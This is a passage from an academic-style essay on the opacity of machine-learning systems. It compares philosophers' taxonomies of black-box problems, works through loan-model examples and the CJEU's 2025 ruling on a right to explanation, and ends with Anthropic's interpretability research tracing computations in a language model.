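- The recursive strategy finishes each bracket before using its result: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1.
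- The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and flips signs where the brackets require it: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1.

Both strategies give −1 at the end, so we could not tell them apart from Ashby's log of inputs and outputs. But just after reading the "3", a network that follows the recursive strategy should hold −1, while one that follows the cumulative strategy should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network, called a diagnostic classifier, to produce a number from the first network's hidden units at each symbol, which they could compare with the two predictions. Over whole expressions, the results fitted the cumulative strategy better.

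This method required the researchers to think of both strategies in advance. A network that used a third one might have fitted neither or, worse, resembled one of them by chance. Reading a number out of the hidden units also does not show that the network uses that number, and it does not identify a part that an engineer could switch off. Similarly, people learn something from a feature detector only if they recognise what it detects.

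### Looking out instead of inside

Zednik argues that for people who mainly want to know why a system behaves as it does, making it transparent means "looking out" at the environment where it learned and now operates, rather than looking inside it. A manager needs to know what a score means for the bank's money, and an applicant needs to hear about income and missed payments, but neither needs to know about unit A.

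This persuasively describes what a good answer mentions, but it goes too far as advice on how to find the answer. If the tank crews had looked only outside the network, they would have noticed that allegiance and weather coincided in the photographs, but they could not have told which one the network relied on. Somebody had to examine the network itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that might have exposed the problem, calculates its heatmap from the network's weights and the activity of its units. An investigator could instead photograph a friendly tank under cloud and see how the network classified it, which requires access to the system but not to its weights. The applicant can do neither, so someone else has to look inside, or at least run tests, on the applicant's behalf. Zednik allows for this when he suggests that society may sometimes have to rely on expert witnesses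 to protect people who cannot follow the facts themselves.

He also gives a legal reason for limiting applicants to why-questions, which is that they own their personal data, while the company owns the structures and processes that handle the data. On his reading, European data protection law may entitle an applicant to know which factors counted, but not how the system represented them or calculated the result, though he notes that lawyers dispute whether the law grants any right to explanation. Ownership seems a weak basis for limiting applicants' questions in this way. If the clerk entered the refused applicant's debt as 10 when it should have been 1, the applicant needs to see the entry and know what units the system expects. Both are what-questions, and the answers to them are the most likely to get the decision reversed.

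### Does everyone in a role need the same thing?

Zednik concedes in a footnote that two people in the same role may need different explanations because their knowledge, training and preferences differ, and then sets the matter aside. It deserves more attention, because one refused applicant may be an accountant who is happy to work through the weights, while another may only want to know which bill to pay first.

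*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that role-based schemes in general tend to confuse what people know with what they need. Designers of these schemes assume that creators want detail about individual cases because they are experts, but an auditor with much less technical knowledge might want the same detail. The paper also criticizes the schemes for treating roles as fairly static, even when they allow for one person having several. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, a study of industry practice by Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), identifies builders, breakers and consumers of models. It finds that what counts as interpretable depends partly on a person's role, but also on what people in different roles work out together at each stage of a project. A person's role therefore gives a developer a sensible first guess about what to explain, but after that it is probably better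 to ask the person.

A more radical objection is that opacity hinders only a system's creators. Zednik attributes this view to Zerilli, Knott and colleagues' *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), and replies that they overlook how varied the other stakeholders are. The attribution is hard to reconcile with what they write. Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to an explanation, because nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. They also say that an explanation can suit its intended audience and be totally inadequate for others, which is close to Zednik's own position. They oppose the demand to inspect a system's inner workings, a standard that they think human decision-makers do not meet either. The two sides seem to agree that a refused applicant does not need the model's weights.

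The objection is nearly right about operators. Zednik gives the example of a bank clerk who does not know that the system requires dates with the year first. A line in the manual would fix that, and the same problem could arise with a payroll program that nobody has called a black box. If every gap in a user's knowledge counts as opacity, then the word covers bad documentation as well as neural networks, and it is less surprising that different people face different kinds. The objection fails for examiners. A regulator who cannot tell whether the model penalises people born abroad cannot do the job, and no manual will help if the engineers have never found out. The objection also fails for applicants, who have nothing to appeal against if they are given no reason for a decision. This does not settle whether such different needs belong to a single problem.

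### When one person has several roles

The loan system spreads its six roles over at least five people, but in many uses of a language model one person holds several roles. Tomsett and colleagues described a simple case of this in 2018. A driver who plans a trip with a phone app enters the destination, picks one of the routes and then has to drive it, and so is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer holds the same three roles, and also becomes a data-subject if the chatbot's developer trains a later model on the conversation.

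Recent work has moved some way towards this. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), which is not specifically about language models, merges two roles by defining the "user" as the person who both interacts with the system and makes the decision. In its example, the user is a doctor who prescribes 50 mg of penicillin when the system recommends 30 mg, and the patient is still a separate person.

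*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on methods for explaining text systems such as language models, and reduces the roles to four: developers, operators, validators and subjects. Its operators include doctors and bankers who use outputs to support decisions, so it too merges the operator with the executor. Data-subjects have no separate category. For developers, the paper recommends circuit tracing, which follows a computation through a network's internal parts. For the other three roles it recommends counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the output. The refused applicant could be told, for instance, that the hidden-layer model would have approved the loan if they had missed one fewer payment.

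Dhar and colleagues match some methods to different roles than Zednik does. He thinks heatmaps are particularly useful to operators, while they list the methods behind heatmaps as best suited to developers and validators. He assigns diagnostic classifiers to creators, while they assign probing, the family of methods that includes those classifiers, to validators. Both sides reason from what a role seems to require, and Dhar and colleagues illustrate their scheme with an imagined case, so neither provides evidence about which explanations actually help whom. Dhar and colleagues accept that one person may have several roles, such as a developer who acts as a validator during an audit. That case is easier to handle than the chatbot user's, because the developer at least knows which role they are in at the time.

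Choosing an explanation by the type of reader can go wrong in health advice. When a language model advises a doctor, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) asks for a clear rationale and an account of causes. For patients, it asks for simple, culturally accessible explanations, and *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) likewise recommends reassuring stories or analogies in everyday language. Such explanations make sense when a doctor has already checked the reasoning. But a person alone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain fits every description of a patient in these papers and also has to decide whether to call an ambulance. An explanation chosen to reassure them could leave out information they need to make that decision.

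Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, offers a way to set priorities by tying opacity to whether the decision-maker or responsible agent can follow the steps from input to output in a timely manner. On this version, the person with chest pain counts first as an executor, and an explanation that takes an hour to work through does not help. But that person will have trouble getting an answer to the executor's usual question. A loan score stands for one thing, the risk of default, and the lender can compare it with what borrowers later do. A chatbot may give medical advice in one sentence and guess the user's mood in the next, so people have to say what each answer is supposed to track in the world before they can ask whether it does.

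## What exactly is opaque: the training, the model or its link to the world?

An engineer at the lender may not know how training produced the weight of −1.5 for missed payments, or how the hidden-layer model turns a particular application into a score. Even an engineer who knows both may not know whether missed payments have anything to do with why people default. Several philosophers have classified opacity by which of these things is unknown, and their terms overlap a good deal.

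### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that a skilled person with full access to a program may still lack. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

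Climate models often lack functional transparency. Modellers join separate models of clouds, oceans, sea ice and vegetation, and get them to work together by adding kludges, which are local fixes with no basis in theory. A kludge can change what the whole program computes, so the original description of the algorithm may no longer be accurate.

Creel illustrates structural opacity with the Dark Energy Survey, whose scientists built the same cosmological model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. For run opacity, she describes balloon-borne telescopes in which cosmic rays flip bits of stored data, a fault that nobody could find by reading the algorithm or the code.

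Creel argues that a person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Someone could trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to a photograph, and so know how the code runs, without knowing why the network classified the photograph correctly or how much each unit contributed.

Two of her categories are rather broad when applied to machine learning. As she says in a note, "functional" covers both the learning algorithm and the algorithm that the system learns. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm and know it well, so the same network can be functionally transparent in the first sense and opaque in the second.

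The term "run" covers even more. Some courts use risk scores that count a defendant's past arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same offences, the scores will be biased. Creel treats this as a problem of run opacity because nobody can detect the bias from the algorithm or the code. But to detect it from even a perfect log of the run, someone would also need to know how arrests relate to offending.

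She also attributes a discovery at Google to run transparency. Researchers started from an image of random noise and repeatedly kept whichever of two random changes a network rated closer to "dumbbell". The final images showed dumbbells with forearms attached, which suggested that the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell on its own. This discovery is as much about what the trained network responds to as about the training data, and it has little in common with finding a flipped bit.

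### Training, inference and updates

Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity separates the two algorithms that Creel groups together. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) applies it to medicine. A network has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. It has inference opacity when they cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input.

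The loan model shows how training opacity can arise. Take the partly trained version, with weights of 0.5 for income and −0.5 for debt, and two borrowers who repaid in full and never missed a payment. Borrower A is the one from the first training example, who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, while borrower B earns $20,000 and owes $10,000. The model wrongly refuses whichever borrower it meets first, and the correction is enough for it to approve the other:

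| Order of records | Final weight for income | Final weight for debt |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The same two records therefore produce different models, and only one of the borrowers influences the weights. Tracing this is easy with two records but hopeless with millions.

Inference opacity can occur without training opacity. If each weight in a spam filter simply reflected how often a word appears in spam, anyone could recount the word to see where its weight came from. But with a million words in the vocabulary, nobody could take in all the reasons a very long email got its score.

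In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished how-opacity from what-opacity. How-opacity concerns how a network changes in response to data during training, not how the finished network works, so the name is a little misleading. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned. In the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, one number stands for friction and another for the frequency of the bounce, so a scientist who fits the equation to measurements learns something about the spring. A network might predict the weight's position just as well with numbers that stand for nothing in particular. Boge worries that scientists will use such networks to make discoveries they cannot explain. In particle physics, for example, a network might put unexpectedly many collisions into one class, and physicists might have no concept for what those collisions share.

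Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, adds update opacity, which occurs when experts cannot say why an updated system gives a different output from the earlier version for the same input. Developers often retrain medical systems because the world has changed since the original training, for instance when a hospital replaces its records software or wealthier patients move into the area. After an update, the system may give a patient a different diagnosis from the one it gave an earlier patient with the same symptoms and history. The doctor cannot assume that the new diagnosis is the better one, because an update that improves accuracy overall may make some diagnoses worse. Hatherley also cites research from 2019 which found that updates disrupt people's sense of when to rely on a system, so that the person and the system together perform worse for a while.

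Hatherley calls update opacity a subtype of inference opacity, but an update also raises a question about training. If the lender updates the partly trained model with borrower A's record alone, an applicant with the same income and debts as A scores 1.8 instead of 0.5. Comparing the two sets of weights shows that income accounts for 0.9 of the 1.3-point increase and debt for 0.4. To learn why the weights changed, the applicant would have to know which record the lender added.

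Hatherley argues that existing post-hoc explanations cannot reduce update opacity because they describe only the current version of a system. That seems too strong, since a developer who had kept the old version could run the same method on both. He suggests building methods specifically to compare versions, and calls the results bi-factual explanations. These would still be approximations and would give a busy doctor more to read. He also considers update cards, which list changes in a system's data, accuracy and known biases, but these wouldn't tell a doctor why a particular diagnosis changed.

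Developers could instead try to make updates less surprising. A compatibility score measures how many of the old version's correct answers survive:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

If the old version got 900 of 1,000 patients right, and the new one gets 930 right, including 855 of those 900, then C is 0.95. The new version is more accurate, but it gets 45 patients wrong whom the old one got right. A higher C would mean fewer of these new errors, but it would not explain any of them.

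### Access, meaning and causes

Facchini and Termine divide opacity into access, semantic and link opacity. Access opacity covers the obstacles that Burrell described, and it can apply to the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. They define access to an element as knowing where it is in the system and what it does there. Even developers can lose access to their own data, because they often have to convert records into a format that a network can use, and frequently nobody can reverse the conversion.

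A person with full access to a system may still be unable to interpret what it has learned or the steps it takes. This is called semantic opacity, and Unit A in the hidden-layer loan model is an example. Facchini and Termine contrast networks with rule-based systems, whose symbols have a standard interpretation.

Link opacity arises when scientists use a system to study something but learn too little from it about that thing's causes, mechanisms or laws. Some laws only describe patterns among measurable quantities. Charles's law, for example, relates the volume of a gas to its temperature, and a learning system could easily find it in a table of measurements. Gauss's law relates electric charge to the electric field, which nobody observes directly, so physicists first had to suppose that such a field existed.

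The weighted-sum loan model has link opacity even though it is easy to read and every feature has a meaning. Its records may show that people who miss payments default more often, but not whether paying an overdue bill tomorrow would make an applicant more likely to repay the loan. Facchini and Termine attribute this sort of limit to learning systems' lack of imagination. It seems to come at least as much from the records, because even a very imaginative analyst would need an experiment, or some assumptions about causes, to tell whether paying the bill would help.

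They use two cases to argue against the common view that rules and decision trees are transparent and networks opaque. They report that some neuroscientists who model human vision on computers regard deep networks as *more* transparent than rule-based models. Both kinds can simulate high-level steps in seeing, but a network also shows how a structure that works somewhat like a brain could carry them out. In the second case, a molecular biologist may want to know how mutations lead to a disease. A decision tree might predict the disease for anyone with a mutation in one gene but not in another. The biologist could follow every branch and learn nothing about the mechanism, so the tree would be as opaque as a network for this purpose.

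The rankings do change, but partly because the meaning of "transparent" has changed. The neuroscientist cannot read a network's weights any better than anyone else, so the rule-based model still has less access opacity. The neuroscientist values information about the brain, and how much of it a network provides depends on how closely it resembles a brain, which is disputed. These examples are good evidence that people who rank models need to say what they want to know, but not that networks are easy to follow.

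### Missing evidence about the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, usually limits understanding more than the model's complexity does. This challenges the common view among philosophers of science that simple models give more understanding than complicated ones. Her argument depends on the difference between understanding a model and using it to understand something else.

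She begins with a very simple model from 1971, in which the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square, and this continues until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, although the rule allows a coin to be heavily outnumbered. Anyone can follow the model, but on its own it shows only that mild individual preferences *could* segregate a city. About twenty years later, researchers tested whether they do and found limited evidence. If all real segregation came from institutional racism instead, Schelling's model would explain none of it.

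So a model can be transparent and still provide little understanding. Sullivan also argues that hidden details often do no harm. A climate scientist whose program calculates factorials need not know which of the two usual methods the computer uses. Similarly, someone using Schelling's model to learn about segregation need not know where a particular coin moved. But she accepts that we could hardly use the model to explain anything if we knew only that it turns scattered coins into clustered ones. She thinks deep networks are less obscure than that, because their developers choose the structure and the training method, test the result on new cases and can use heatmaps to check roughly what it responds to.

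Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers about equally opaque. One of them, Deep Patient, was built by researchers at Mount Sinai and trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. In a test on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work." It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often a patient had been tested revealed little. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Deep Patient shows that records can predict illness, but it doesn't explain why a particular person falls ill.

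Sullivan mainly contrasts the other two. In 2017 Esteva and colleagues trained a network on photographs of melanomas and healthy moles, and reported that it classified new photographs better than dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, and they rely on appearance to decide whether to intervene. A doctor can therefore use the network to help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. The training photographs showed mainly white skin, so the network is unreliable for other patients. Sullivan treats this as a limit on which patients the explanation covers.

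In 2018 Wang and Kosinski applied roughly the same method to sexual orientation, using photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, the network could tell someone who identified as gay from someone who identified as straight with an accuracy of 91% for men and 83% for women. They took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth affects both sexual orientation and facial features. But many of the features the network used were grooming habits and conventions for dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Other research also counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network predicts how people describe themselves but gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

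If the melanoma and sexual orientation classifiers are equally opaque but only the melanoma classifier helps people understand its subject, opacity cannot explain the difference. Sullivan attributes the difference to the evidence linking each model to the world, which is strong for melanoma and weak for sexual orientation.

This comparison supports her claim that evidence matters, but it gives weaker support to the claim that opacity matters less, because she holds opacity constant. A direct test would compare an opaque model with a clear one backed by equally good evidence.

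It may also be impossible to gather the evidence without examining the model. Suppose dermatologists had usually laid a ruler beside the moles that worried them, and the network had learned to detect rulers, as the tank classifier in Zednik's story learned to detect sunshine. The medical research on moles would still be sound, but it would not support this network's diagnoses. Sullivan partly allows for this, since she says heatmaps can reveal when a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Her argument works best after someone has checked the model for such shortcuts.

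Another worry is that dermatology, not the network, provides the understanding in the melanoma case. Sullivan replies that a model can still help to explain things once the link is secure, and that this one may discover new visual patterns. But new patterns would not have decades of research behind them, so link uncertainty would be highest where the network had most to add.

Other philosophers disagree about how much evidence can do. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that a generic network, built with little guidance from theory, does not meet the conditions for representing a phenomenon scientifically. If so, more evidence may not be enough to repair the model's link to the world. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) is closer to Sullivan's view. It uses cases from science to argue that opaque networks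 can lead to justified breakthroughs because they are only one part of a longer process of discovery.

Sullivan later gave opacity a larger role. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that how much evidence a model needs depends on the harm that wrongly accepting it would cause. People have used claims linking facial features to character to justify racism and eugenics, so a theory that connects faces with sexual orientation needs more evidence than a rival without that history. She adds that higher stakes also call for more transparency about how the model produces its outputs, so outside evidence alone is no longer enough.

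### Which names stand for the same thing?

The table groups the terms by what a person does not know.

| What is unknown | Names for it | Who could know it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data went into training | Part of Facchini and Termine's access opacity | Developers, if they can still read their records | Disclosure and documentation |
| How the data led to these weights | Training opacity; Boge's how-opacity | For a large network, perhaps nobody in detail | Simpler training methods |
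| How the trained model gets from input to output | Inference opacity; part of Creel's functional opacity; part of access opacity | Experts, if the model is small enough | Smaller models, post-hoc explanations |
| What the model's inner quantities mean | Semantic opacity; Boge's what-opacity | Someone with a concept that fits them | Feature detectors, new scientific concepts |
| How the code carries out the algorithm | Creel's structural opacity | Programmers | Code maps, a second program to compare |
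| What happened on one occasion | Creel's run opacity | Operators with logs and access to the machine | Better logs and hardware |
| Why two versions disagree | Hatherley's update opacity | Developers who kept both versions | Bi-factual explanations |
| Whether the model's pattern holds in the world | Sullivan's link uncertainty | Researchers who study the subject | Clinical trials, independent data |
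| Why the phenomenon happens | Facchini and Termine's link opacity | The same researchers, or nobody yet | Experiments, hypotheses about causes |

Training opacity and how-opacity are the same thing. What-opacity and semantic opacity are nearly the same too, since both concern numbers that predict well without standing for anything recognisable. Burrell had already raised that problem with the examples of a spam filter and a digit recogniser.

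Inference opacity is narrower than access opacity. If a company keeps a small model secret, outsiders lack access to it, but an expert who inspected it would understand it. Inference opacity also differs from semantic opacity. The points from units A and B completely explain how the hidden-layer model reached the refused applicant's score, but they don't explain what unit A means.

The names most likely to mislead are "link uncertainty" and "link opacity". Facchini and Termine say that their "link opacity" resembles Sullivan's "link uncertainty", and both concern the relation between a model and the world, but a model can have one problem without the other. The melanoma classifier has little link uncertainty, because doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. It still has link opacity for a biologist who wants to know how a mole becomes malignant. Testing the classifier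 on another 100,000 photographs might persuade more doctors to rely on it, but the biologist would still have to study the cells.

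## Is there one problem underneath the many?

Burrell, Creel, Sullivan and others have together named more than a dozen kinds of opacity. Whether these are separate problems depends partly on what people count: the causes of opacity, the measures that would help, or the harm it does.

### Three ways to count

Suppose a lender uses the hidden-layer loan model and refuses the applicant with two missed payments. The applicant does not know why, for three reasons: the lender keeps the weights secret, the applicant could not read them anyway, and nobody can say what unit A means.

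There are three causes but only two remedies, test runs and repayment records. None of the causes prevents the lender from changing one entry in the application, running the model again and reporting the new score. A regulator could look for discrimination by ordering many such runs. Test runs cannot show whether the scores match what borrowers later do, so the lender also needs repayment records.

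There are at least four harms. The applicant cannot contest the refusal, the regulator may miss discrimination, the lender may be turning away good customers, and a loan officer who thought the applicant was a safe risk has no way to decide whether to accept the model's decision. Hatherley discusses a medical version of the last harm, the reconciliation problem, in which a specialist recommends one treatment, the system recommends another, and the doctor cannot question the system as they would a colleague.

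Legal writers often treat the causes of opacity separately from its harms. ASCL's *AI's "Black Box" Problem* divides opacity into proprietary, complex and natural types, a list close to Burrell's, and then discusses why any of these is a problem. One answer is that black boxes may lead to worse decisions. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) describes a harm that remains even when the decision is right. In common-law systems, appeal courts look for errors in a judge's reasons, and failure to give reasons can itself be a ground for appeal.

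So the same loan system has three causes of opacity, two remedies and four harms, and one of these numbers can change without the others changing. If the lender publishes the weights, it removes one cause but perhaps none of the harms. If the lender uses the model only to choose which applications a clerk reads first, it prevents most of the harm without removing any of the causes.

### Four problems, two of them genuine

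In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) argue that the black box problem looks like one problem because four problems overlap. They imagine an algorithm that recommends sentences for repeat offenders after searching a database too large for any person to read.

The *opacity* problem is that nobody can say which pattern in the database led the algorithm to a sentencing decision. Brożek and colleagues dismiss this problem. They argue that the designers at least know how the algorithm looks for patterns, which is more than anyone knows about a judge's mind.

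The *strangeness* problem comes from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. It makes a judge's decision seem understandable even though the mental process behind it is hidden. People find it hard to interpret an algorithm this way once they know how it works. Trains and telephones stopped seeming strange with familiarity, but algorithms may not, because nobody thought that trains made decisions.

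The paper illustrates the *unpredictability* problem with a deep-learning system that only adds pairs of numbers between 1 and 100 and has been right several million times. Nobody would demand to see inside it, because it always gives the expected answer. People dislike surprises, even though they build learning systems to find what they would have missed.

The *justification* problem arises if a decision is justified only by the reasoning that led to it. Brożek and colleagues reject this condition because, on their reading of the psychology, people usually decide first and find arguments afterwards. They propose a system that works the same way, in which one module learns from past cases which decision to make and a second works backwards from the decision to a legal argument for it. If the second module finds no acceptable argument, it can reject the decision and prompt the first for another.

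They conclude that strangeness and unpredictability are genuine problems, while opacity and justification are not. But their case against opacity doesn't address what an offender would ask, which is what pattern the sentence depended on. The designers know how the algorithm searches for patterns, but not which one it found. If judges are just as hard to follow, the offender would have been no better off without the algorithm, but still lacks this information.

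They also concede that only trained specialists may fully understand a sophisticated algorithm, so the people it affects should get a simplified description of how it works. Without one, the algorithm would remain a black box to some of those people. This is Burrell's expertise opacity, and it seems to bring back much of the problem they dismissed.

The two-module proposal has a weakness as well. Suppose a lender's first module rejects an applicant because of their postcode, and the second justifies the rejection by citing two missed payments. The applicant reapplies once the missed payments are too old to count, and the lender rejects them again. The justification may have met every legal standard, but it misled the applicant about what to change.

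### Symptoms and diagnosis

*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) begins with what working scientists and other commentators say about the opacity of machine learning. They complain that certain things are hard to do, such as predicting a model's outputs accurately. Beisbart treats these difficulties as symptoms and asks whether the right diagnosis is Humphreys's epistemic opacity, which is a person's lack of knowledge of some relevant element of a process.

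He finds that it applies to some forms of machine learning and partly causes the difficulties. Another partial cause is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models.

A payroll program shows how these two causes differ. Nobody follows its millions of additions, but an accountant can say that it works out each person's gross pay, calculates the tax and subtracts one from the other. That description is enough to predict what the program will do and to notice when it goes wrong. Anyone can work through the few steps of the hidden-layer loan model, but nobody has a description of it above the level of arithmetic. People would call the loan model a black box, not the payroll program, which suggests that the missing description matters more than the number of steps.

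According to Beisbart, "opacity" could be an umbrella term for all the difficulties, or it could name one specific problem that turns out to be crucial in explaining them. Medicine has terms of both kinds, such as "dementia" for a group of symptoms with several possible causes and "tuberculosis" for an infection with one group of bacteria. The narrower use would be more helpful to someone trying to resolve the difficulties, provided that such a crucial problem exists. Beisbart's account also concerns scientists' difficulties, so it does little to explain those of an outsider whose main obstacle is a trade secret.

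### One problem with a variable

Hatherley quotes a 2022 definition by Wadden that covers many cases. On this definition, a black box problem occurs whenever the relevant stakeholders cannot currently understand why a system reached its decision, because they cannot understand the system itself. Like Humphreys's definition, it depends on who is trying to understand the system, and that person's purpose is presumably part of what makes them a relevant stakeholder. Hatherley also reports a rival view, which he attributes to Zednik, that there are many black box problems rather than one.

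These views are closer than they sound. The word "unaffordable" also has one definition, but whether it applies depends on the person. A flat may be unaffordable to a nurse because the rent is too high, and to a student because landlords require a large deposit. The word means the same thing in both cases, though we wouldn't expect one policy to help both people. Wadden's definition likewise gives a single test of whether somebody has a black box problem, but the people who meet it may need different solutions. The definition also leaves out Sullivan's link uncertainty, because a doctor may understand a model perfectly and still lack evidence that its pattern holds among patients.

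One can easily reach a much larger total. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) proposes distinguishing kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which part they use to explain it. With only three parts, say the data, the training procedure and the finished model, there could be nine kinds. Such a list may be useful to researchers, but its length is weak evidence that there are nine separate problems.

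It is easier to compare the positions by considering what each would lead us to expect in two cases. In the first, a customer is dealing with a company that keeps its system secret. In the second, researchers have full access to a model and all the relevant skills.

| Position | Customer and secret system | Researchers with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Several separate kinds | Ending the secrecy will not make the system understandable | Something stays opaque without secrecy or lack of skill |
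| Brożek and colleagues | A simple description and a justification found afterwards are enough | No serious opacity remains, because the researchers know how training works |
| Beisbart | No clear prediction | Knowing every weight is not enough, and higher-level descriptions help |
| One problem with a variable | What counts as an explanation depends on what the customer has to do | An explanation that helps researchers may be useless to others |

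### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, to tell her about the logic involved. The firm went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret.

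In 2019 the court found that the firm had broken the law. The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not let her understand her score. A second court, in Vienna, later had to enforce this decision. It saw clear signs that the information CK had received was wrong, because the score the firm gave her indicated very good credit.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the firm must disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The firm was also to provide a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the law requires.

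The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does, and that the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The right's main purpose is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it.

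According to the judgment, a company must meet this duty by describing the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, even if the system is complex. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For credit profiles, the Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

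In the loan example, the refused applicant would have reached the passing score with $2,500 more income, $2,000 less debt or one fewer missed payment. All three explanations are true, but a lender that mentions only income chooses for the applicant what to work on. Räz points out that contrasts can concern models and data as well as inputs. An applicant might reasonably ask whether last year's version of the model would have approved the loan, and a list of changes to the application would not show this.

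Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had ruled out access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. The Court interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

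The judgment shows that secrecy and incomprehension are separate problems, since either can be resolved without resolving the other. A company that discloses its formula still owes an explanation, but it may be able to give one without disclosing the formula, by reporting which changes would have altered the result. This supports Burrell's division by cause and the simpler distinction in *Institutional black boxes pose an even greater risk than algorithmic ones* between rules that no human can interpret and rules that somebody keeps secret.

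Yet the Court applied the same standard to both obstacles, asking whether CK could understand enough to contest the decision. The view with a variable leads us to expect this, and it can also explain why the expert asked for the formula. Someone who wants to check whether the firm told the truth needs more information than someone who wants to know what counted against her. The judgment is evidence only of how EU law treats these obstacles, and another legal system could treat them differently.

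The ruling gives less support to Brożek and colleagues. The simplified description they recommend is close to what the Court requires, but a justification found after the decision would not meet that requirement where it differed from the procedure actually applied. Beisbart and Räz argued in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022) that people who invoke a right to explanation want the reasons that justify a decision, and that finding these reasons requires some explanation of how the system decided. CK's case supports this, since she could hardly contest a refusal by arguing about a score that had not led to it.

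What a company should do is less clear if it uses a large neural network. The company can easily calculate which changes would alter the output, but its engineers may be unable to state the principles the network applied. The Court said only that information about such changes "could" be sufficient.

### Researchers with full access

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have the weights of its language model, Claude, and as much expertise as anyone. Yet the company's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do." These researchers work in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to discover the computations inside a trained network from its weights and activations, which are the values its units take for a particular input.

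Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a version called Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most units in such a network do several seemingly unrelated jobs, so it doesn't help much to name them one by one. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million units of its own. Only a few of these are active at once, and each often matches a concept that people recognise. (The researchers call them "features", but they are not inputs like income or debt.) For each prompt, they then followed four steps:

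1. Run the prompt and record which replacement units are active, adding a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original.
2. Calculate how strongly the active units affect one another and the output, and draw the result as a graph.
3. Remove whatever contributes little, and group units with related meanings by hand.
4. Suppress or activate a group in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

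When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas units with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from the Dallas units to "Austin", so the model partly relied on a shortcut.

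In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" units, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found signs of planning like this in about half of the poems they examined.

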